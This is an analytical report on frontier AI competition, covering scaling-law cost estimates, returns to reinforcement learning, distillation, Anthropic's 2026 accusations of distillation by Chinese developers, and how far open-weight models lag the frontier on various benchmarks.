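### What the paper could and could not test

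To look for convergence, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared the scores of the best model overall with those of the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, using data from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The gap on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was widest in 2023–2024 and then narrowed considerably. But these prices are what users pay to run the models. A developer can spend heavily on training a model that is cheap to run, so the result is weak evidence about training budgets.

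The paper's evidence on training itself is inconclusive. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so the paper uses parameter counts instead, which are available only for open-weight models. By this measure, the gap between small and large models appeared constant or growing. The paper's formula predicts that the gap will peak in about 2027 for models with 7 billion parameters, which the paper treats as state of the art around 2023. A gap still growing in 2025 therefore fits the theory, but it would also fit a theory in which the gap never closes.

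The paper's derivation applies to models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. As such a model improves, it has fewer and rarer skills left to learn. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) change what there is to learn, and they can take a model beyond human performance. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are uncertain whether their theoretical model holds in those cases. They make a similar exception for contests between AI systems, where a small advantage can decide the outcome.

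Fogelson and colleagues add that leaders may keep their best methods secret, which would slow the shared progress that smaller developers depend on. In their framework, the gap on a meek measure could widen for years, but it eventually closes as long as some progress continues to spread.

### How fast methods improve

The 2.8 figure for algorithms came from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates range from below 2 to 60.

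The lowest estimate comes from a contest to train a small model to a set loss as fast as possible on fixed training data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) finds that the winning entries, compared with GPT-2, imply a gain of about 1.6 times a year. Including better data raises the estimate to about 2.2 times.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) puts the rate at about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2 and 50. This guess includes better data and the training that follows the initial text prediction, both of which the contest leaves out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6, with results for individual model families ranging from 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest estimate, which measures how quickly the compute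 needed to match an existing capability falls.

The table shows how much these disagreements matter for r. It keeps hardware at 1.4 and, for the leaders, growth in spending at 3.57.

| Exponent α | Yearly gain from methods | Years per halving, fixed budget | Years per halving, leaders | Leaders' cost ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.155 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 15 |
| 0.155 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 0.155 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 4 |
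| 0.155 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.093 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 36 |
| 0.057 | 2.8 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 350 |

Faster progress in methods lowers r but cannot bring it down to 1 while budgets keep growing, because r is the factor by which the budget grows over one halving. The exponent affects r more than the rate of progress does. Even without the discredited exponent of 0.057, plausible inputs give values of r from about 3 to more than 30.

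Better methods may also help some developers more than others. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed individual innovations from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations had saved less than half the compute. They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, and found that its compute advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 8-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

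Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by today's standards, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

If that is right, a large budget buys better returns from research as well as more compute, and *Meek Models* overestimates how well a developer with a fixed budget can do. But Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and that the conclusions extrapolate about five orders of magnitude further.

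### Returns to reinforcement learning

Much of the recent improvement in mathematics and coding comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which developers apply after pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. In RL, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the returns to reinforcement learning (RL) from charts that OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 models. By his estimate, raising a model's score from 20% to 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition, takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute, or about 100 times as much inference compute if the model is instead allowed to reason for longer.

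Those poor returns did not matter at first because RL was such a small part of the cost of training. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase takes RL from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, which raises the total cost by only 9%. Once RL and pre-training use the same amount of compute, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. In the simple model r is steady, but here a new technique makes progress cheap for a while and then costs climb steeply.

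Ord expected RL to bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before it became too expensive, and he believed progress from pre-training had stalled. That progress has since resumed, as OpenAI's own measure of its base models shows. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a forum post, estimated that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10^27 operations to train, twice as many as Grok 4 took.

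Returns to RL may also have a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

gain = (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute, C_mid is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a model gets halfway to the ceiling at C_mid, three quarters of the way at 3 times C_mid, and seven eighths at 7 times C_mid. Each halving of the remaining distance takes twice as much extra compute as the one before, so r is 2 before any savings from better hardware.

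No amount of compute can take a model past the ceiling, but spending on experiments can raise the ceiling by finding a better training recipe. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

Measurements from 2026 have not settled whether the ceiling matters in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted the results of a 14-billion-parameter model well with both an S-curve and a formula that has no ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's loss after pre-training predicts its performance after RL, so a developer that wants better results from RL still has a reason to pay for lower loss, at the cost implied by the scaling law. None of these studies gives a value of r to compare with the leaders' 9, because they measure test scores rather than loss. They show diminishing returns,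 however, so they give no reason to think that RL has made further progress cheap.

### The rising cost of running the best models

Longer reasoning moves part of the cost from training to use, where it recurs with every question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks in science, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

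A record score can cost more even as inference gets cheaper, because the best models use far more tokens. In the paper's example, the price of inference falls to a tenth, but a 1% improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, so a record score costs ten times more than before. On the science benchmark, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending per run. Spending made much less difference on the other two benchmarks.

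The range of 3 to 18 is rough because only five to seven models per benchmark set a record in the period, and the prices include whatever profit the sellers made. The trend still matters to developers as well as customers, because RL requires a model to attempt huge numbers of problems during training. If each attempt by a frontier model costs several times more every year, training on the same number of problems becomes much more expensive.

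## How followers catch up for less than the leader spent

The scaling law gives the cost of training a model with the methods and chips available at the time. A follower can pay less, because the leader has already done some of the work and because the same training run gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers whether such savings could make up for having only a tenth of the leaders' compute. Such a follower can try to invent better methods faster than the leaders do, reproduce the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models to improve its own. Only inventing better methods could put it ahead, because the other two approaches can at best help it catch up.

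A saving narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new method halves the cost of training for both, the tenfold difference in compute remains.

Epoch AI doubts that followers will out-invent the leaders. A shortage of compute pushes a developer towards efficiency, and trying an unproven method costs less when the training run is small. DeepSeek has invented a more compact way for a model to store its working memory and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. But the leaders can test ideas at larger scale and pay more for talent. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Most of a follower's savings must therefore come from what it learns or takes from others.

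### Papers, hints and people

A follower can learn a method from a published paper and skip the experiments that led to it. An announcement that something works reveals much less, but it comes sooner and can be enough. Epoch AI's best example is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. DeepMind published the details the same day the team published its own paper. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, but it scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

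Reasoning models spread faster. After OpenAI released the first one, o1, in 2024, several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. It has also heard that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If that is true, the first to copy the technique was another leading developer, and OpenAI's announcement did not narrow the gap between large developers and small ones.

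Researchers who change employers can take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which ideas failed. Nobody seems to have measured how much this saves. Some researchers move from leaders to smaller developers, for example from OpenAI to Mistral AI in France, but others move the other way, especially from universities into the large companies. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, describes Silicon Valley researchers going home and discussing their models' technical secrets with friends, which mostly helps companies in the same region. Chinese developers build openly on one another's work, and Lambert thinks this could let a breakthrough spread among them much faster, though the leaders can also read the Chinese developers' papers.

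Economists have tried to measure such spillovers in other industries. One estimate cited by Epoch AI is that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their R&D by 10%. Market value and compute are different measures, but an effect of that size is unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Reproducing a method also takes time. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing during those months.

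### Learning from a stronger model's outputs

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to possible next words. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, people now use the word more loosely, for training a model on text that a stronger one has written. A follower can get such text by paying for access to the leader's model, if the leader allows it.

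This can pass on abilities that the student lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares the two ways of improving a small model. Reinforcement learning made it more reliable at problems that were already within its reach, whereas training on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning let it solve problems that had been beyond it. The training data was modest: about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek used it to train several of Alibaba's Qwen models, with these results on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a test of advanced science (GPQA):

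| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that it reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given GPQA score several-fold, and a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude. A developer that cares about one narrow skill can therefore save a great deal of compute, but those savings are a poor guide to what it would save in matching a frontier model in general.

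There is less evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on what distillation saved. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they are based on, and human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from these cases that distillation can save several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold.

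The smallest models benefit least from a strong teacher. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently gain from long chains of reasoning or from larger teachers. They learned more from shorter, simpler examples, and a mixture of simple and difficult ones worked better than either kind alone. According to *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026), this is because developers train strong reasoning models to solve problems, not to explain solutions in a way that a small model can follow. The limitation matters most to a follower that wants a model that is cheap to run, since a large flagship model can learn more from its teacher.

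Distillation also saves a follower money only because someone else has paid to train the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation beats ordinary pre-training when a teacher already exists, up to an amount of compute that rises with the size of the student. If a developer has to train the teacher as well and wants only one student, it does better to train the student directly. A leader can spread the cost of a teacher over many small models, but it has no stronger model to distil its next flagship from.

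Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model then learns more from its own attempts than from a teacher model's answers. Epoch AI agrees that a follower still has to build the practice problems and run that training itself.

### What waiting saves

A follower that trains its model later pays less even if it copies nothing in particular. At the rates of progress in *Meek Models* (1.4 times a year for hardware and 2.8 for methods), a follower that trains d months after the leader pays this share of the leader's cost:

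1 / 3.92^(d/12)

The table adds two of the higher estimates for methods, 10 and 60 times a year, with hardware still at 1.4.

| Months behind the leader | Methods improve 2.8× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26% | 7% | 1% |
| 6 | 51% | 27% | 11% |
| 3 | 71% | 52% | 33% |
| 1 | 89% | 80% | 69% |

The discount shrinks as the follower gets closer to the leader. In the 2.8 column, cutting the delay from twelve months to six doubles the follower's cost. Still, a follower with the same methods and chips never spends more than the leader. That condition is doubtful for Chinese developers, because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips and Epoch AI considers China behind in making its own. Chinese companies can, however, rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones.

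### Whether a tenth of the compute is enough

Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, although a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that. Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic about followers in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a Minnesota Law Review essay responding to legal scholars who fear that the enormous cost of training will leave the market to one or a few firms. They accept that the best model is very expensive to train, but argue that a follower can cheaply train one just as good six months later.

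The argument that followers can catch up for less than the leader spent rests on two claims. Training costs halve every eight months, and capability follows a power law, so a model nearly as good as the best needs far less compute. By analogy, if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the 19th century, a competitor could soon have built a second line and undercut the first. The main example is DeepSeek's V3, which was much better than GPT-4 but cost just over $5 million to train in 2024, compared with over $100 million for OpenAI's model.

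The two models came out 21 months apart. If costs halve every eight months, $100 million would fall to about $16 million over that time, so DeepSeek did better than the trend. Over six months, the same trend would save only about 40%. For a follower to match a model six months later at a tenth of the cost, costs would have to fall a hundredfold a year, and only the highest estimate of progress in methods comes close to that.

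A follower saves more by accepting a slightly weaker model. Under the power law, with the exponent of 0.155 from the previous section, reaching a reducible loss 10% above the leader's takes only 54% of the compute. If the follower also trains six months later, applying the table's 51% brings its cost to about 27% of the leader's. A threefold saving from distillation would reduce that to 9%. These savings may overlap, since better data contributes to more than one of them. Still, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could plausibly complete the final training run of a slightly weaker model half a year later.

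The disagreement is about the cost of the work before the final run. Critics of the $5 million figure point out that it leaves out the research that made such a cheap model possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now build a model like V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has done the research. That is a good answer for a follower that wants another V3, but matching the next frontier model requires new experiments, and followers do pay for them. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 12% of MiniMax's R&D compute, excluding its video models, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%. OpenAI's share was close to that, at 10%. If followers could just copy the leaders' research, final runs would take up much more of their budgets. At MiniMax's ratio, a company with a $5 million final run would spend about $40 million on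 R&D compute in total.

The two analyses also concern different kinds of competition. Epoch AI asks who can build the best model, while Goldstein and Salib ask whether customers have a good alternative to it, because that limits what the leader can charge. A follower that stays six months behind is competitive by Goldstein and Salib's standard but not by Epoch AI's.

However, a follower that catches up does not always offer customers better value. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the frontier in July 2026 but had no clear economic advantage over its competitors after adjusting for speed and the number of tokens it used. This finding concerns the cost of running a model and is only indirect evidence about the cost of training one.

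### The disputes over Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their own models on Claude's answers. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

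Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extended the accusations to seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
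| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic alleged that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training.

Three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, made similar accusations against six Chinese firms. China's foreign ministry called them unfounded smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique. It said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, 2026, *China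 firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). Its reported statement did not address particular companies or counts. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article on the June accusation, reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to kick away the ladder.

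American developers also use Chinese models to train their own. The investment firm Sequoia Capital reports that Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. Thinking Machines could lawfully use Moonshot's open model this way, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models.

Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's attributions, which rely largely on its own account data, and the company has a commercial interest in the matter. Even if the counts are right, they measure how much text the followers collected, not how much their models improved. Still, the amounts would be large enough to matter. Epoch AI calculates that, at 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax could have gathered 100 billion tokens by February, 25 times as many as the R1 distillation used.

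Leaders can try to restrict followers' access to their models' outputs. Anthropic now shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the original and asks some users to verify their identity. Anthropic says stronger safeguards on its Fable model led Z.ai to turn to an older Claude model and a model from another American developer. Uren doubts that such measures can do much more than divert followers to other sources. A grey market already sells Chinese users access to Claude for 70% to 90% below the official price, and some resellers also sell logs of the conversations to AI developers.

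Withholding a model altogether works better. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. But a leader that keeps its best model from most customers gives up much of what it could earn from it. Followers can also use other teachers. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* points out that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers. Interconnected, a technology blog, expects that losing access would set some Chinese developers back only temporarily. Independent developers would suffer most, because large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

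## How large the lead is and whether it is shrinking

On the broadest public measure, the best open-weight models have mostly trailed the frontier by four to eight months since early 2025, with no clear trend. The claim that followers take half as long to catch up in each new era rests on a handful of comparisons and depends on the choice of models. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading developers, is too small for the tests to measure.

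### Five catch-up times

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used different tests for each of their three eras. For early scaling they used school mathematics, short programming problems and factual questions. For the agent era they used long coding tasks, web research and office work. They set the best result in each era to 100, scaled the other models' results to it and averaged the tests.

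In the first era, catching up took nearly 17 months, from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, to July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 would make it almost 20 months. In the era's second comparison, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, close enough to GPT-4o's 95.5 to count as catching up.

| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Catch-up time |
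|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 17 months |
| Early scaling | GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 7.5 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (new version), May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

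Across all five rows, most of the fall in the lead happened within the first era, and the lead in the reasoning era was no shorter than the 7.5 months just before it. The decline looks regular, from 17 to 8.5 to 4.8 months, when each era is represented by a single model.

Each era's catch-up times also come from different tests, and researchers choose in hindsight which model opened an era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because it was the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 did better on their tests. Each frontier release has probably also become a smaller improvement on the last, which makes it easier to match. The average interval between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third.

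On the agent-era tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had come out only 37 days earlier. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their own daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks.

### The lag behind a moving frontier

The rise in the average ECI lag from three months to four is not evidence that the gap is growing. Epoch AI's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The later four-month figure is well inside that interval, and the two calculations average in slightly different ways.

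Both estimates make the followers look closer to the lead, because they count a model as caught up when the difference in scores is not statistically significant. In the 2026 version, an open-weight model needed to beat an earlier leader in only 5% of resampled sets of results. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the lag rose from four months to six. The average gap of 8 points supports the longer figure. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

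The table applies the strict comparison to individual models, using Epoch AI's scores up to early August 2026. Each model listed was the best open-weight model when it came out. Its lag is the time between the release of the newest frontier model it outscored and its own release.

| Open-weight model | Release | Newest frontier model it outscored | Months behind | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
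| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | GPT-4o | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1-mini | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (new version) | May 2025 | o1-mini | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | o3-pro | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 6.4 | 7.6 |
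| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 | 5.2 |

The gap has widened and narrowed more than once. In July 2023, Llama 2 70B was nearly 13 points behind GPT-4. A year later the gap was down to 1 point, largely because the frontier rose only 4 points in the 15 months after GPT-4. Reasoning models then widened it again, to over 10 points by June 2026. A month later, Kimi K3 cut it in half.

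A single release can therefore make the trend look like convergence or divergence. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K3's 90% interval alone is consistent with any lag from 4.4 to 7.9 months. The table also shows followers' lags at release, when they are smallest, since a follower then falls further behind until its next release.

Even for a single closed model, estimates of the lead vary widely from test to test. On the ECI, DeepSeek-R1 overtook o1-preview after 4.3 months. On SemiAnalysis's tests, a later version of R1 did so after 8.5 months. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code, no open-weight model had matched OpenAI's first reasoning models after 11 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), which reported the WeirdML results, found that Llama's 405-billion-parameter model had taken more than a year to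 match GPT-4. It concluded, tentatively and from very little data, that the gap was not shrinking.

All three analyses can be right. Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 within five months, both on the ECI and on SemiAnalysis's tests. But Opus 4.5 never led the ECI, because Google had released the higher-scoring Gemini 3 Pro six days earlier. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to outscore Gemini 3 Pro, 7.9 months after Gemini's release. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the frontier was 7.6 points above it, and the gap widened to nearly 11 points three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

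If SemiAnalysis had timed every frontier model on a fixed set of tests, its average catch-up time would probably have been close to Epoch AI's strict lag. The halving comes from picking one or two models per era and changing the tests between eras. A steady lag is therefore the safer assumption for the earlier calculation of what a leader must earn.

### How the choice of tests changes the gap

The followers' lag is smaller on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. According to yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag on that index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older, on this index, but was more than eight months behind on the ECI.

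The two indexes also give different lags for Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The lags differ mainly because the indexes contain different tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and followers have improved fastest in coding. In Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a vendor's blog post, the lag on a coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags grew moderately. The average across all the tests stayed flat at just under five months. One could thus predict parity by Christmas from the coding index or a permanent five-month gap from the average.

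Tests that have become too easy hide gaps too, and the ECI corrects for this with a method from educational testing, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability c, the benchmark's difficulty d and a slope s:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(c − d)))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50% on it. Suppose s is 0.2 and one model is 10 points more capable than another. If the weaker model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the two score 50% and 88%. If it is 20 points above, they score 98.2% and 99.8%. The gap in scores has shrunk from 38 percentage points to less than two, although the gap in capability is the same.

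RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, found that open and closed models had both effectively solved GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022. By late 2024, DeepSeek's open model matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96%. These scores show that both models could do school mathematics, but they are very little evidence of which was better at harder tasks.

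Tuning to public benchmarks probably also inflates the followers' scores, since Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. Kimi K3's ranking depends heavily on which benchmarks are chosen. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 reports that K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems.

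### Delays and unreleased models

Release dates can hide part of a lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released the related Fable 5. Followers also delay releases, so the hidden part of the lead is the leader's delay minus the follower's. If a leader waits 114 days and a follower releases at once, a public lag of five months means a technical lag of almost nine.

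Cloutier and colleagues point out that longer safety testing does not explain why recent catch-up times are shorter, because GPT-4's delay was nearly twice as long as Fable's. But today's lags are shorter, so Fable's delay is a larger correction in proportion to them.

Models that a developer never offers to the public, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, are harder to account for. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 estimates its ECI at about 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. The public frontier reached that level 16 days later, with GPT-5.5 Pro. But Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos from 24 February, two months before GPT-5.5 Pro came out. Counting Mythos therefore lengthens the lead by between two weeks and two months. Outsiders cannot make the same correction for unannounced models, or tell how much those models help with the developer's research.

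Mythos also shows that the newest model's lead can be longer than a backward-looking lag. That lead has to be forecast, because it depends on how long the follower will need to catch up. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trends in ECI scores and expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and early March 2027, 8.6 to 11 months after its announcement. That is about twice the backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forecast assumes that each trend continues in a straight line, but Kimi K3 had just jumped well above GLM-5.2 in a single month.

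### The gap between the leading developers

A comparison of open and closed models says little about the contest between Anthropic and OpenAI, since both keep their best models closed. Epoch AI's scores at the start of August 2026 put the best models of the large American developers, and Moonshot's for comparison, in this order:

| Developer | Best model | Release in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
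| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 154.3 | 152.1–156.6 |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.5 | July | 153.9 | 152.4–155.9 |

First and second place are less than a point apart, and their intervals overlap almost completely. In an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, but new results and a recalculation reversed the order. In August, three of the five American developers ranked below an open-weight Chinese model, so a developer that is American or keeps its models closed is not necessarily among the leaders.

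GPT-4 topped the ECI for 352 days. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was o1's 98 days. Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change of leader, but some of the increases are within the margin of error, so the true leads were probably somewhat longer.

Developers also hold the lead much longer than individual models do, because they often replace their own leading model with a better one. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI held first place on the ECI for all but about six weeks, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3 Pro were ahead. OpenAI replaced its own leading model several times. But its rivals were seldom far behind. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were each about four months behind when they came out in April and May 2026. Twelve days after Opus 4.8, Anthropic released Fable 5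 and took the lead.

LM Arena ranks models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question, then turns the votes into Elo ratings like those of chess players. According to Aigazine's summary of an analysis by LM Arena, the leading model now stays in first place for about 35 days on average, drops out of the top five within five months and leaves the top ten after about seven. 心怡 (2026), in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* ("the bigger the capital spending, the shorter the lead"), counts 21 changes of leader in 39 months, an average of nearly eight weeks in first place. Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place the longest, for five months.

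The same article cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, in which the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 Elo points of one another. Under the standard Elo formula, a model with a 25-point lead would win about 54% of comparisons. Google and xAI look much closer to the top here than on the ECI. This may be because votes on everyday questions are a weak test of the most capable models, as two good answers to an easy question are hard to tell apart.

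### A more crowded frontier with lasting strengths

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, asked when such a contest should make developers converge, and then looked at whether they have. In their model, N developers divide their investment among several skills, such as coding and mathematics. Developer i receives

u_i = 1/(N − 1) · Σ_j Σ_k w_k · σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) − c(x_i)

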